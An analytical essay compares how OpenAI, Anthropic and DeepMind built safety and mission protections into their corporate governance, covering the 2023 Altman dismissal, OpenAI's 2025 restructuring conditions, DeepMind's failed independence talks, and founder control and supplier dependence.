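The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and nobody outvoted them. They lost because the company would have been worth very little without its staff and its supplier. Staff may have acted out of loyalty, fear for their shares or a belief that the company served its mission better under Altman, and it isn't clear from their letter which. Whatever their motives, the company's stated mission didn't ensure that they would side with the board responsible for it.

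The directors hadn't named a safety problem, though, and a law firm's later review blamed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The dispute therefore wasn't simply between safety and speed. A specific, alarming test result might have kept more of the staff on the board's side. The directors also explained themselves very badly, which made it easier for employees to assume the worst.

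Anthropic's investors and customers asked that weekend whether the same could happen there. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it couldn't. A spokesperson later said that the Trust had no power to remove the chief executive or any other employee, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had advised OpenAI and spoken with Anthropic about the Trust's design, thought it could happen.

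Hadfield seems closer to the truth. The Trust can't dismiss Amodei, but a board majority can, and it would face the same threats as OpenAI's directors did. Anthropic's employees have far more money at stake than OpenAI's did in 2023, and the founders who would oppose the board have led them for five years. A cautious director would expect to lose and might not try to dismiss him. This deterrent probably matters more than the exact number of seats.

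### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's old structure also capped investors' profits. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Restructuring of AI Startups*, treats this cap and Anthropic's Trust as two models of the same approach, in which a start-up builds its concern about AI risk into its legal form. The cap conflicted with OpenAI's need to raise money. In December 2024 the company proposed to become a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would hold shares but give up control. It had a strong incentive to restructure by the end of 2025, because that year's $40 billion funding round could otherwise shrink to $20 billion.

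The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say because they oversee charities, and the nonprofit was registered in one state and based in the other. OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control in May 2025, after talks with both of them. In October they let a revised version go ahead on several conditions:

- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the directors of the business and can remove them.
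- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety and security committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair must not sit on the board of the business, and within a year the Foundation must have at least two such directors. The two boards had otherwise been almost identical.
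- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

OpenAI's investors got rid of the profit cap, so both sides gained something. On paper, OpenAI's new structure is stronger than Anthropic's where it matters most for a release. OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' returns when they decide a safety question, while Anthropic's have to balance safety against those returns. OpenAI's committee also has an explicit right to stop a release, whereas Anthropic's trustees would have to work through a divided board.

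A public official can also enforce these conditions, whereas enforcing Anthropic's balancing duty is up to its shareholders. But officials can change their minds or leave office, and a critic quoted in Fortune expected OpenAI to ask the attorneys general for changes if its structure got in the way of a listing at a good price. Even so, the agreement is harder to loosen than one OpenAI could change without the two officials.

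The Foundation also has a conflict of interest that Anthropic's trustees lack. It can give away more if the business grows, so its directors have a charitable reason to favour growth. Its stake was worth about $190 billion at the March 2026 funding round's valuation of $852 billion, if only that round had diluted its original 26%. The committee's strong powers matter only if it uses them. OpenAI cited its own alignment standards when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but that is not evidence that the committee forced the decision.

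### DeepMind's request for independence

DeepMind tried to get comparable protection after it had sold itself. When Google bought the company in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never published the members' names. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more independence. One option they sought was the kind of legal structure nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal that May.

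DeepMind had very little to bargain with. Google owned all of it and paid for its research. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019. Its leaders could have resigned, but they would have left the computers and most of the work behind. Google could also reasonably object to funding an organisation it no longer controlled. Google later merged DeepMind with Google Brain and made the combined unit more commercial, which an independent DeepMind might have refused.

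Anthropic's founders planned its Trust before the company raised most of its money, so investors who disliked it could choose not to invest. OpenAI's nonprofit also existed before the company had investors, which is why the attorneys general had something to protect in 2025. Three companies are too few to establish a rule, but keeping an existing restriction on investors seems much easier than getting an owner to accept one later.

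### Takeovers, founders and suppliers

Anthropic's rules give very strong protection against a hostile takeover. A bidder who bought every share that the founders don't own would spend more than half a trillion dollars, but would have only 38.7% of the general votes, no say over the Trust's three directors, and no power to replace the chief executive. The same rules would defeat a revolt by shareholders who wanted faster releases. Etsy had no such defence in 2017, when an investor with about 2% of the shares helped set off a change of management.

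They would also defeat shareholders who wanted more caution. Mark Zuckerberg has a similar majority at Meta, and for years the company resisted shareholders who raised child safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about child safety, The Straits Times reports. Founder control is therefore good for a mission only as long as the founders interpret it well.

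Anthropic's founders could sincerely decide that speed serves the mission. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and it will lose to rivals if it fails. Each founder also holds shares worth about $20 billion at the offer price, although they have promised 80% of their wealth to charity. Founders who already believe that falling behind would be dangerous don't need pressure from investors to move fast. The Trust is the only internal body designed to resist the founders, and it needs the seventh director's vote to succeed.

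The Trust would be stronger if it could appoint the seventh director without the founders' consent. The trustees could then guarantee a board majority for delaying a release, but this would give a few outsiders more power over a company they don't run. Anthropic could instead copy OpenAI and let a safety committee halt a release without a full board vote. The committee could act on one model without threatening the chief executive's job, which would make a repeat of Sam Altman's firing in November 2023 less likely.

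Neither change would reduce Anthropic's dependence on suppliers. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares with no general votes, but they rent the company much of its computing power and bring in a large part of its sales. Microsoft had no vote in 2023 either. If the board ordered a long pause, Anthropic would still owe about $70 billion for computing over the following year. If it stopped paying, its suppliers could rent the same chips to a rival.
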